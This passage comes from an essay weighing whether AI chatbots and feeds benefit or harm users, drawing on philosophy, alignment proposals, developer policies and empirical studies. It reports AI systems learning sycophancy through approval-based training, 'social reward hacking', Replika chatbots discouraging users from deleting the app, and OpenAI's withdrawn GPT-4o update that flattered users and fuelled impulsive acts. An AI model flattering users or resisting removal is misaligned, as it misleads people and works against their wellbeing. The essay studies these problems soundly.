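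They also argue that AI's benefits are mostly instrumental, meaning they help people get other good things, whereas many of its threats are to things that are good in themselves, such as reasoning and friendship. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't tell us how to weigh the benefits against the threats. Robotic surgery is only instrumentally good, but a patient who survives because of it may get another twenty years of friendship.

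Whether the prediction about companions holds depends on what they replace. A companion that takes up the evenings a teenager would have spent with friends is different from one that talks to a housebound widow after her carer has gone home. VanderWeele and Teubner call the long-term harms likely, but accept that researchers still need to study loneliness over the longer term and how users form relationships. Their call to end a whole class of products goes further than the evidence supports.

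Pope Leo XIV raised similar concerns in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). Case and VanderWeele explain in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI* that Leo asks whether a technology helps people become more humane, relational and responsible. He warns that relying too much on AI can weaken creativity, judgement and genuine relationships, especially when people mistake a machine's output for neutral truth. He applies long-standing ideas in Catholic social teaching, including human dignity, the common good and subsidiarity (the principle that larger institutions should not take over what individuals, families and local groups can do for themselves).

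The reviewer in Comment thinks Vallor needs religious ideas like these. Vallor describes humans as biological machines that make themselves, and the reviewer asks why such machines shouldn't hand unpleasant tasks to other machines. One possible answer is that a creator made people to depend on one another, but only readers who believe in the creator can accept it. Vallor could reply that people can agree that friendship matters without agreeing why, and the wide agreement about the ingredients of wellbeing suggests that they mostly agree it matters.

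### The experience machine and the letter-writer

Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard test of whether satisfaction is enough. You float in a tank while neuroscientists give you whatever experiences you like, believing you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives us only the feeling of doing so. He then imagined a transformation machine, which would make you the kind of person you wished to be, and a result machine, which would produce any effect you wished to have on the world. He still thought something was missing, and suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, which no machine can do for us.

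A chatbot that drafts, plans and decides is most like the result machine. A companion app is more like the experience machine, although its users generally know that there is no friend at the other end. Many people share Nozick's reluctance to plug in, which counts against hedonism, but some of that reluctance may be attachment to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for their real lives, and nearly half would have stayed. Asking a chatbot for a training plan also doesn't commit a person for life, as plugging in would.

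A case without deception is harder for the critics. Tom, a retired surveyor, has always disliked writing letters. He now has a chatbot write all of them, including condolences and complaints to the gas company, and he tells his friends so. He has thought about it carefully, knows that his writing will get worse, and is glad to be rid of the chore.

The worries about autonomy and adaptive preferences don't apply to Tom. He acts on the desire he wants to act on, and he disliked letters long before a chatbot could have influenced him. His character doesn't obviously suffer if he stops writing to the gas company. But writing a condolence letter to a friend whose husband has died would give him practice in sympathy, because he would have to think about the man and about what she could bear to read. If he visits her instead, he may get more of this practice than before, but he gets none if he neither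 writes nor visits.

The friend has an interest in this too. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest that one might well prefer a present one's spouse chose thoughtfully to one an AI system picked without the spouse's knowledge. Similarly, Tom's friend may value a clumsy letter because he spent an hour thinking about her, and a better one that took him ten seconds can't replace it. She has lost something, however content Tom is. But this is a complaint about how he treats her. To show that Tom himself is worse off, a critic has to hold that writing to friends is good for a person whether or not he cares about it. Anyone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants on reflection will deny this.

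### Replies to the critics

When critics claim that something is good for Tom whatever he wants, many people suspect them of paternalism. *Perfectionism* is the view that some ways of living are better than others regardless of people's wants, and perfectionists often add that institutions should promote the better ones. Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, describes supporting people's "moral and intellectual perfectibility" as the only acceptable use of AI. Taken literally, that rules out a lot of harmless entertainment. Even the Cosmos Institute, which shares many of her concerns, fears that personalised nudging could turn soft paternalism into something closer to "soft totalitarianism".

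But perfectionists don't have to force anyone to live well. Nussbaum wanted governments to guarantee people the opportunity to live well and let them decide whether to take it. Someone with plenty of food, for example, is free to fast. Under her approach, schools could teach Tom's grandchildren to write letters and leave Tom alone. VanderWeele and Teubner mostly advise users and developers, although they would also hold developers legally accountable for products that hinder human relationships.

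Defenders of the technology can also argue, as they do about writing, that people who lose one skill often gain others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests, drawing on Vallor, that people who lose technical skills to AI could develop judgement and virtue instead. This might work if they delegate spreadsheet work, but not if they delegate the judgement too. The paper also concedes that there is no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always delegate first. And unlike most skills, patience and fairness will not become obsolete when a new machine arrives.

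The critics' case is weakest on evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, only 21 of which concerned AI. Those 21 relied heavily on self-reports and mostly examined abilities such as critical thinking and creativity rather than character. The review also looked only for harms and did not assess the quality of each study, so it can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

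A few studies bear more directly on character. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which employees did a business-consulting task either alone or with generative AI. Those who used AI agreed more afterwards that morality is relative. In a separate survey, employees who used AI more also tended to be more relativist, and greater relativism predicted more misconduct at work and more leniency towards other people's misconduct. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) discusses a finding by Köbis and colleagues that people request more dishonesty when they can give a machine a general goal than when they have to specify each action. That may only show how people act when they have an excuse, and they might be as honest as ever without one. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more troubling, because it found a difference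 in what people believed. But that difference was measured after a single task, and someone can become less certain that morality is absolute without becoming a worse person.

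## The view that the effect depends on design and use

Other people doubt that serving desires has any single usual effect. They think the same language model or ranking software can leave a user better or worse off, depending on what its makers optimise it for, how much control the user has over it and what state the user is in when they start. For example, a tutoring program can give hints instead of answers, and a platform can rank the same posts by something other than predicted engagement.

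The view is hard to disagree with when stated that loosely, since the effects of almost any technology depend on how it is designed and used. It becomes useful when its holders say which conditions matter and how a company could meet them.

### Aiming at more than avoiding harm

In AI research, *alignment* means making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that the field has focused on preventing harm and needs a second programme aimed at flourishing. Nine of the sixteen co-authors list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they say the views are their own.

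Proponents of positive alignment define it as the development of AI systems that stay safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. This support should fit the user's situation and allow for many ideas of the good life. Users should set its aims ("user-authored"), and many separate bodies should share the oversight ("polycentric").

Laukkonen and colleagues draw an analogy with the history of psychology. For most of the twentieth century psychologists studied mental illness and learned a lot about treating it, but someone can test well for depression without knowing what a good life is. In the same way, a chatbot can obey every safety rule and still be a bad adviser. When Ruth's chatbot told her she was wise to listen to her body, it broke no rule about weapons or self-harm. Training on approval doesn't fix this, because people may prefer flattery to truth,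 or a quick answer to understanding. Developers could ban each fault as they discover it, but some of the damage would come first, and new faults will appear as systems do more. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a system trained towards people's real good would avoid flattery and distraction without a separate rule against each.

This hope is probably the most important claim in the paper, and it is largely untested. The paper supports it by analogy with findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, which is weak evidence about how to train a language model. A chatbot trained to care about Ruth's growth might stop flattering her and start preaching. The paper also accepts that harm prevention has clearer criteria for success. People who disagree about almost everything can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone build a bomb, but they will find it harder to agree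 on how Ruth should spend her evenings.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition" to avoid imposing one idea of the good life. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot in January to hold her to three exercise sessions a week, even if she later makes excuses. When it challenges her excuse in March, it is following her instructions. If the company had built the chatbot to nag because it thought everybody should exercise more, the chatbot would be following the company's instructions instead. Laukkonen and colleagues compare good guidance to that of a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement is better than the client's but who leaves the final choice to the client. Someone who wants a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

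They would also spread the power to set values among many groups. A few companies might train the underlying models, and schools, charities and local communities would then adapt them, so that a parent could buy a homeschooling version from an educational charity. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI and recommender systems to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values". They admit that their own position isn't neutral, because it relies on individual agency and open disagreement, which some cultures reject.

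### When the user changes too

Guidance by consent works best if Ruth's goals stay fairly stable, but a chatbot she talks to every day may change them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research has usually treated people's goals as stable and formed before the AI system gets involved. They propose studying *socioaffective alignment*, which concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and its user create together. Over months, the chatbot may influence both what Ruth wants and how she judges its answers, and so affect any ratings developers use to check whether it serves her goals.

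Kirk and colleagues think this matters more as systems become personalised and do more on the user's behalf. People tend to feel they are in a relationship when each side affects the other, neither is easy to replace, and past conversations carry over into later ones. A chatbot that remembers Ruth's knees, her husband and her bad week in March is harder to replace, whether or not it feels anything for her.

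The main danger Kirk and colleagues describe is *social reward hacking*. In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, as when an imagined cleaning robot knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses flattery, affection or other social cues to get longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone planning it. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that Replika companion chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

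They then set out three conflicts within a single person, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- **Competence.** A system can satisfy what Ruth wants now or challenge her for the sake of what she will want later. Designers might add friction, meaning small obstacles that make her try something herself before the chatbot does it.
- **Autonomy.** A system that helps her choose also affects what she chooses, and Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preferences from undue influence.
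- **Relatedness.** A companion may ease loneliness while making ordinary people, who get tired and disagree, seem like hard work.

The proposal identifies these conflicts but gives no way to decide, for example, how much discomfort in March is worth how much fitness in June. It does give researchers a definite task, which is to follow the same people over a long period in their ordinary lives. Kirk and colleagues note that much of what scientists know about people's responses to computers comes from experiments lasting one session. This is also why nobody yet knows how strong most of these effects are.

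### What developers say they are aiming at

Some AI companies have published aims similar to these proposals. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the document it uses in training to describe the character it wants its chatbot, Claude, to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to get better at coding. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. They also warn against moralising, needless caveats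 and condescension.

By this standard, Claude should write Tom's letters to the gas company, since he has thought about it and is glad to be rid of them. Ruth's case is harder because she wants to be fit but has never said whether she wants to know how to plan a training week, so Claude would have to ask or guess.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also wanted ChatGPT to help someone think through whether to break up with her boyfriend, without giving her the answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

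OpenAI puts more emphasis on leaving people alone. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, explains that to avoid paternalism, the company made as many rules as it could into defaults that users can override. For example, if a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, ChatGPT should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a rule that users cannot override. The rule supports people's ties to the wider world and discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

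These are stated aims, not measured results, and both companies say their models may fall short of them. OpenAI describes its document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the document, and Anthropic has reported how Claude handles conversations about suicide and how far it has reduced sycophancy. But these tests examine the chatbot's answers, so they can't show whether Ruth ends the year more capable or with more friends.

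A chatbot could also easily meet some of these aims without helping people. Askell and Carlsmith want people to leave conversations feeling better off, and OpenAI tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. The chatbot that excused Ruth's skipped week would do well on both.

### Whether AI amplifies what people bring to it

People using the same product often fare differently, so design can't be all that matters. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that a companion chatbot intensifies a person's existing emotional state. Someone fairly secure may become more secure, while someone in distress may become more distressed. They attribute this to a lack of friction. A human partner sometimes gets bored or objects, which can interrupt a bad train of thought, but a chatbot tends to go along with it.

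The evidence comes from interviews with 30 people in ongoing romantic relationships with AI, all recruited from a Chinese-language online community. The researchers recorded more than 62 hours of conversation and also observed the community. Participants described good, neutral and bad effects on their lives. One woman, four months into her relationship, had been afraid that the platform would change its rules and take her partner away.

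Interviews like these are useful for forming a hypothesis, but they provide only weak evidence for it. The researchers had no comparison group and relied on people's own accounts of their lives. They recruited people whose relationships were still going, so they would have missed most of those who had left because they got bored or were hurt. Romance is also an unusual use of a chatbot, so we can learn little from the results about using one for homework or fitness plans.

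The hypothesis also risks fitting any result, because we can always say afterwards that users who did well were already resilient and that those who did badly were fragile. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's wellbeing before they start using AI companions. Suppose one group begins with a score of 40 out of 100 and another with 60. If companions harm everyone equally, the scores might fall to 35 and 55. If companions amplify existing differences, the groups should move apart, to perhaps 35 and 65. If companions mostly help lonely people, the groups should move closer together, to perhaps 50 and 62. The researchers would also need a comparison group of similar people without companions, because people with unusually low scores tend to score nearer the average next time even if they don't use one.

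Amplification can't be the whole explanation. Ruth didn't want a flat stomach in January, so the app could hardly have amplified that desire. Kirk and colleagues open their paper with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to. He may have been lonely without knowing it, but if we can always assume a hidden desire, no case could count against the amplification view.

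Under the amplifier idea, designers still share responsibility for an AI system's effects because they decide how much it amplifies. A company might nonetheless like the idea because it seems to put the blame on users. Pang and colleagues recommend design changes, including more friction and more help for users in noticing how the relationship is affecting them.

### Whether good design can survive the market

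Critics of the conditional view often grant that companies could build chatbots that are good for people, but doubt that many will. Companies that sell companion apps gain from their users' attachment, much as the alcohol sellers Mill described gained from excessive drinking. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises.

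OpenAI replies that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will pay for a subscription. Subscriptions are a better arrangement than advertising that brings in more money the longer people stay, since a subscriber who gets an answer quickly costs less to serve and may be just as willing to renew. But people also renew out of habit or attachment. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. By the same logic, a chatbot that is frank about skipped workouts may lose customers to one that isn't.

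Companies don't always choose what users like best. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. But that fault was obvious, and the company might have kept a milder, more profitable one. Well-intentioned companies can also cause harm by accident. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, and inadvertently destabilised some of them.

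Laukkonen and colleagues propose changing the incentives by having governments set broad goals for flourishing and license private regulators to check whether companies meet them. This might help, but auditors can count toxic replies far more easily than they can tell whether a million people are living better. Laukkonen and colleagues also propose a market in adapted models, but nothing would stop people from buying models that flatter them.

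The objection is compatible with the conditional view, since commercial incentives are among the conditions, but it makes the view less comforting. If few companies have good reason to build the helpful version, most users will get something close to what the critics predict, even though a better product is possible.

### Who decides what Ruth needs

Other people worry about what happens if companies succeed in designing for flourishing. A company that does this has to decide what flourishing is and apply its decision to what may be hundreds of millions of people, more than most governments rule. OpenAI gives this as a reason for restraint. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticize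 Anthropic for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law.

Defenders can reply that no neutral option exists. When Ruth says she has skipped a week, the chatbot has to respond somehow, and whether it comforts her, speaks frankly or asks what went wrong, its response reflects some idea of what is good for her. A developer that just trains on approval is also making an unacknowledged choice about what is good for her.

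That seems right, but some choices are more intrusive than others. A chatbot that is frank by default, but that Ruth can tell to stop, treats her much as Mill thought a friend should, unlike one with a long-term plan to improve her that she has never seen. Human rights law would give companies a standard they did not write and is useful for setting limits, but it doesn't address whether Ruth should hear comforting or frank words.

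Companies have also asked the public how AI models should behave. As Laukkonen and colleagues recount, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which recruited a representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed, but it kept the final say and rejected some proposals, including one to allow erotica, as too risky.

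Letting each user choose is a better answer to the charge of paternalism, provided she can see her choice and change it. Ruth could ask for frankness in January and reconsider in June. But many people never change their settings, so they will get the company's default.

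## Do clicks and approval show what people value?

Companies choose those defaults largely by looking at what users click on, how long they stay and which answers they approve of. The underlying assumption is that people's choices show what they want, which economists call *revealed preference*. Those who think AI systems mostly do good need some version of this assumption, because otherwise Ruth's repeatedly opening the video app is little evidence that it benefits her. Critics think her behaviour may only show what she finds hard to resist. People who think the effect depends on design can agree with both, but they then have to say when behaviour is a good guide.

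### One user, two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love crisps, or he may have been hoping that someone would take them away. If he had finished a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume that he wanted more.

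They turn this into a mathematical model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to Ruth's impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the model counts only what that self gains as a benefit to her. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

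- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that her reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the chance that an item sets off her impulsive self and keeps her watching.

Her reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, her impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each, so:

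expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the company finds videos that hold Ruth's real interest for longer, *q* rises, and she stays longer and benefits more. If it finds videos that are harder to stop watching, *p* rises, and she stays longer and benefits less. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell which has happened.

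An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the time Ruth spends on each item would be worth 2 to her elsewhere. Feed A gives her 3 per item and she watches 10 items, so she gains 10 × (3 − 2) = 10. Feed B gives her an average of 1 per item and she watches 30, so she ends up with 30 × (1 − 2) = −30. Feed B scores three times as high on time spent, although Ruth would have been better off not opening it. This could happen even if Feed B opened with the same ten videos as Feed A, worth 3 each, and followed them with twenty that gave her nothing.

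The reflective self in the model foresees this, though, so it would never open Feed B. To lose 30, Ruth has to misjudge the visit, perhaps by believing every evening that she will stop after ten videos. But even if she judges correctly, the company can take away most of the benefit. Suppose it starts with Feed A and gradually makes the videos harder to stop watching. When *p* reaches 0.5, she watches 11 items and gains 8. At 0.8, she watches 14 and gains only 2. Once *p* passes about 0.83, a visit is no longer worth it and she deletes the app. The company's figures for time spent would keep improving until then. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly go "cold turkey".

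The company in this model wants its users to be happy but harms them because it misreads their behaviour, so better intentions alone wouldn't fix the problem. The company can also go wrong when content isn't moreish. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching when one short video would have told her what she needed.

The model also partly supports defenders of these systems. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything has about equal value, choosing whatever people spend most time on works almost as well as choosing what benefits them most. Gripping videos can also be more enjoyable, in which case some moreishness is worth having. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that Ruth's reflective self is the one to listen to, which their model can't prove. Sugden, who doubts that people have a single true set of wants, would probably object to that assumption.

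### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the ranking used by Twitter, now X, with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants viewed these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with the chronological feed, so by revealed preference the ranking was better.

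Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a tiny difference (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, and the chosen ones were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranking favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and reading the tweets it chose left people feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

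These results are far from Feed B. The ranking did about as well as the simple alternative for most tweets and modestly worse for political ones. We might expect this from a formula that counted one reply, however angry, as much as 27 likes. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. X has since replaced its ranking, so the audit is better evidence about ranking by predicted reactions than about what X shows people today.

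### Time that people would rather not spend

Ruth might like every video she sees and still watch too many. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much of people's social media use comes from failures of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

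Only a randomly chosen group had access to the binding time limits mentioned earlier, and over twelve weeks that group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a fall of 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which someone who trusted herself to stop would have no reason to do.

In a separate test, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly habitual, since people who use less now want to use less later.

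Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a 31% reduction. Of those minutes, 22 come fairly directly from the experiment with limits. The rest depend on assumptions about how habits build up, so the 31% figure is less certain than the 16%.

People also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that treats time spent as a measure of satisfaction will be roughly right about the first group but will greatly overestimate how satisfied the second group is.

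The same research gives some support to the view that social media does more good than harm. Participants who had no limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%. If most people know roughly how long they will stay, few can misjudge their visits as badly as Ruth misjudges Feed B. The payments improved participants' wellbeing slightly, mainly by helping them concentrate, and had no clear effect on their happiness, anxiety or depression. Overuse costs the United States about $20 billion a year, according to the brief, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. So even if a third of the time people spend on an app is against their better judgement, they can still gain from having it.

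The participants were volunteers, the study began early in the pandemic, and the surveys helped people choose limits that matched their ideal use. A limit buried in a phone's settings would probably do less. But short-video feeds have become far more common since 2020, and they may be harder to stop watching.

### Apps that their users would pay to abolish

Estimates of a platform's value usually measure what each user would lose by leaving while everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong comparison. A user whose friends all make plans on an app may want a lot of money to leave it and still prefer that it didn't exist.

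Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their answers. They first priced leaving alone, then leaving when the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or would have to receive, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to leave.

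| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others had offers too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone taking part to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 to quit with everyone else. The $79 difference is roughly the dollar value of not being left out. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, a popular app lowers *W*, the value of doing something else, because there is less to do elsewhere once everyone is on the app. People then use the app more even if it has not improved.

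Students placed a positive value on navigation apps even when the whole campus would lose them, so they did not simply dislike technology. But only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. The researchers would also carry out the group deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were more eager to be rid of the app. Older people, whose social lives depend less on these apps, might answer differently.

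The chatbot valuations described earlier also come from asking people about giving up chatbots individually. If some students use chatbots mainly because their classmates do, those figures could hide a similar trap, though this is a guess and the pressure is probably weaker than on a social network.

### How approval comes to reward flattery

Chatbot developers rely more on approval than on time spent, but a slight bias in raters' judgements can strongly affect the finished chatbot. Suppose Ruth writes that sit-ups will burn the fat off her stomach, which is false. The numbers that follow are also invented.

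1. Raters see many pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it. They pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it is pleasanter to read or because they believe the mistake too.
2. The reward model, also known as a preference model, learns to predict these choices. In the standard method, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Odds of 55 to 45 give the agreeable answer a lead of about 0.2.
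3. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, while keeping it fairly close to how it behaved before. In the idealised version, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by *e* to the power of 0.2β, where β is how hard the developer pushes for a high score.
4. If the chatbot originally agreed with 30% of such mistakes and β is 10, it will now agree with about 76%.

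Nobody in this example wanted a flatterer, and the raters were close to evenly split. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result. When the developer trains lightly for high scores, agreement with mistakes increases if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrections. When the developer trains heavily, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough. This training can only amplify an existing tendency, so it has little to amplify in a chatbot that almost never agrees with mistakes. The researchers found that such gaps in score were common in their experiments, and they propose subtracting a calculated penalty from the scores of agreeable answers.

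Sharma, Tong and colleagues found evidence of this bias in real raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though truthful answers had an advantage too. The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model behind the chatbot Claude 2. A persuasive argument for the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive argument, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

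Those percentages overstate the problem, because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of thousands of false answers. Training on the scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and some kinds were present before that training began. So Sharma and colleagues showed that approval can reward flattery, but not that approval is its main cause.

A team at Meta has since found a weaker bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the more agreeable answer won 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one won 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, and only 1.5 points in a five-country set of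 comparisons designed to capture diverse values. In many cases, the gap was largest where the user was right.

But when the user had made an unsound claim about morality or another person, the kind of case that worries critics, Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, with a gap of 23.4 points. In the five-country data, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what the developer asks them to consider. Even a small average bias may still do harm, because training can amplify it.

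Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than human approval. Putting a profile of the user just before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Telling an AI grader to value qualities such as supportiveness increased such agreement by about 3 points in a small model. So a developer could stop using human ratings and still produce a chatbot that tells Ruth what she wants to hear.

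### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when it started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

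OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally went well. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

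By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

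This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company described it as an early assessment. Since OpenAI made several changes together, the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is much better evidence that testing can miss problems, because users approved of the update in a trial and OpenAI decided within days that it was bad for them. The trial missed sycophancy blatant enough for people to notice, so it would probably have missed a milder version too.

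### Which measure to trust

Companies can also be misled if they ignore what people do and ask them what they want instead. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant, based on what the participant had said about them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. Asking people what they want to read may therefore give them a feed that never challenges their views. This isn't inevitable. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without users seeing more of their own side.

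Answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later brief on the student experiment, reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would have paid for their campus to leave. For Instagram the pattern was reversed, as 57% said they would prefer a world without it and 46% would have paid. One question was about a world without the app and the other about a month without it on one campus, so both answers may be sincere. But a regulator who relied on just one of these figures could misjudge how many users feel trapped.

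Whether people act or speak seems to matter less than whether they had time to think, knew the relevant facts and had something to lose by answering carelessly. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, yet it misled OpenAI. Setting a time limit is an action, and it reflects more thought than most survey answers.

Clicks are good evidence for small choices between similar things. If Ruth picks a yoga video over a rowing one, the app can reasonably offer her more yoga. But clicks are poor evidence of how long she wants to stay. A limit she set in advance and has kept for weeks should count for more than an extra hour at night. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also compare how long people stay with how long they wanted to, and check whether longer visits leave people more satisfied. Someone deciding whether an app is good for a school or a campus should ask how much people would pay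 to have everyone leave, because the payment a person would want for leaving alone partly reflects the fear of being left out.

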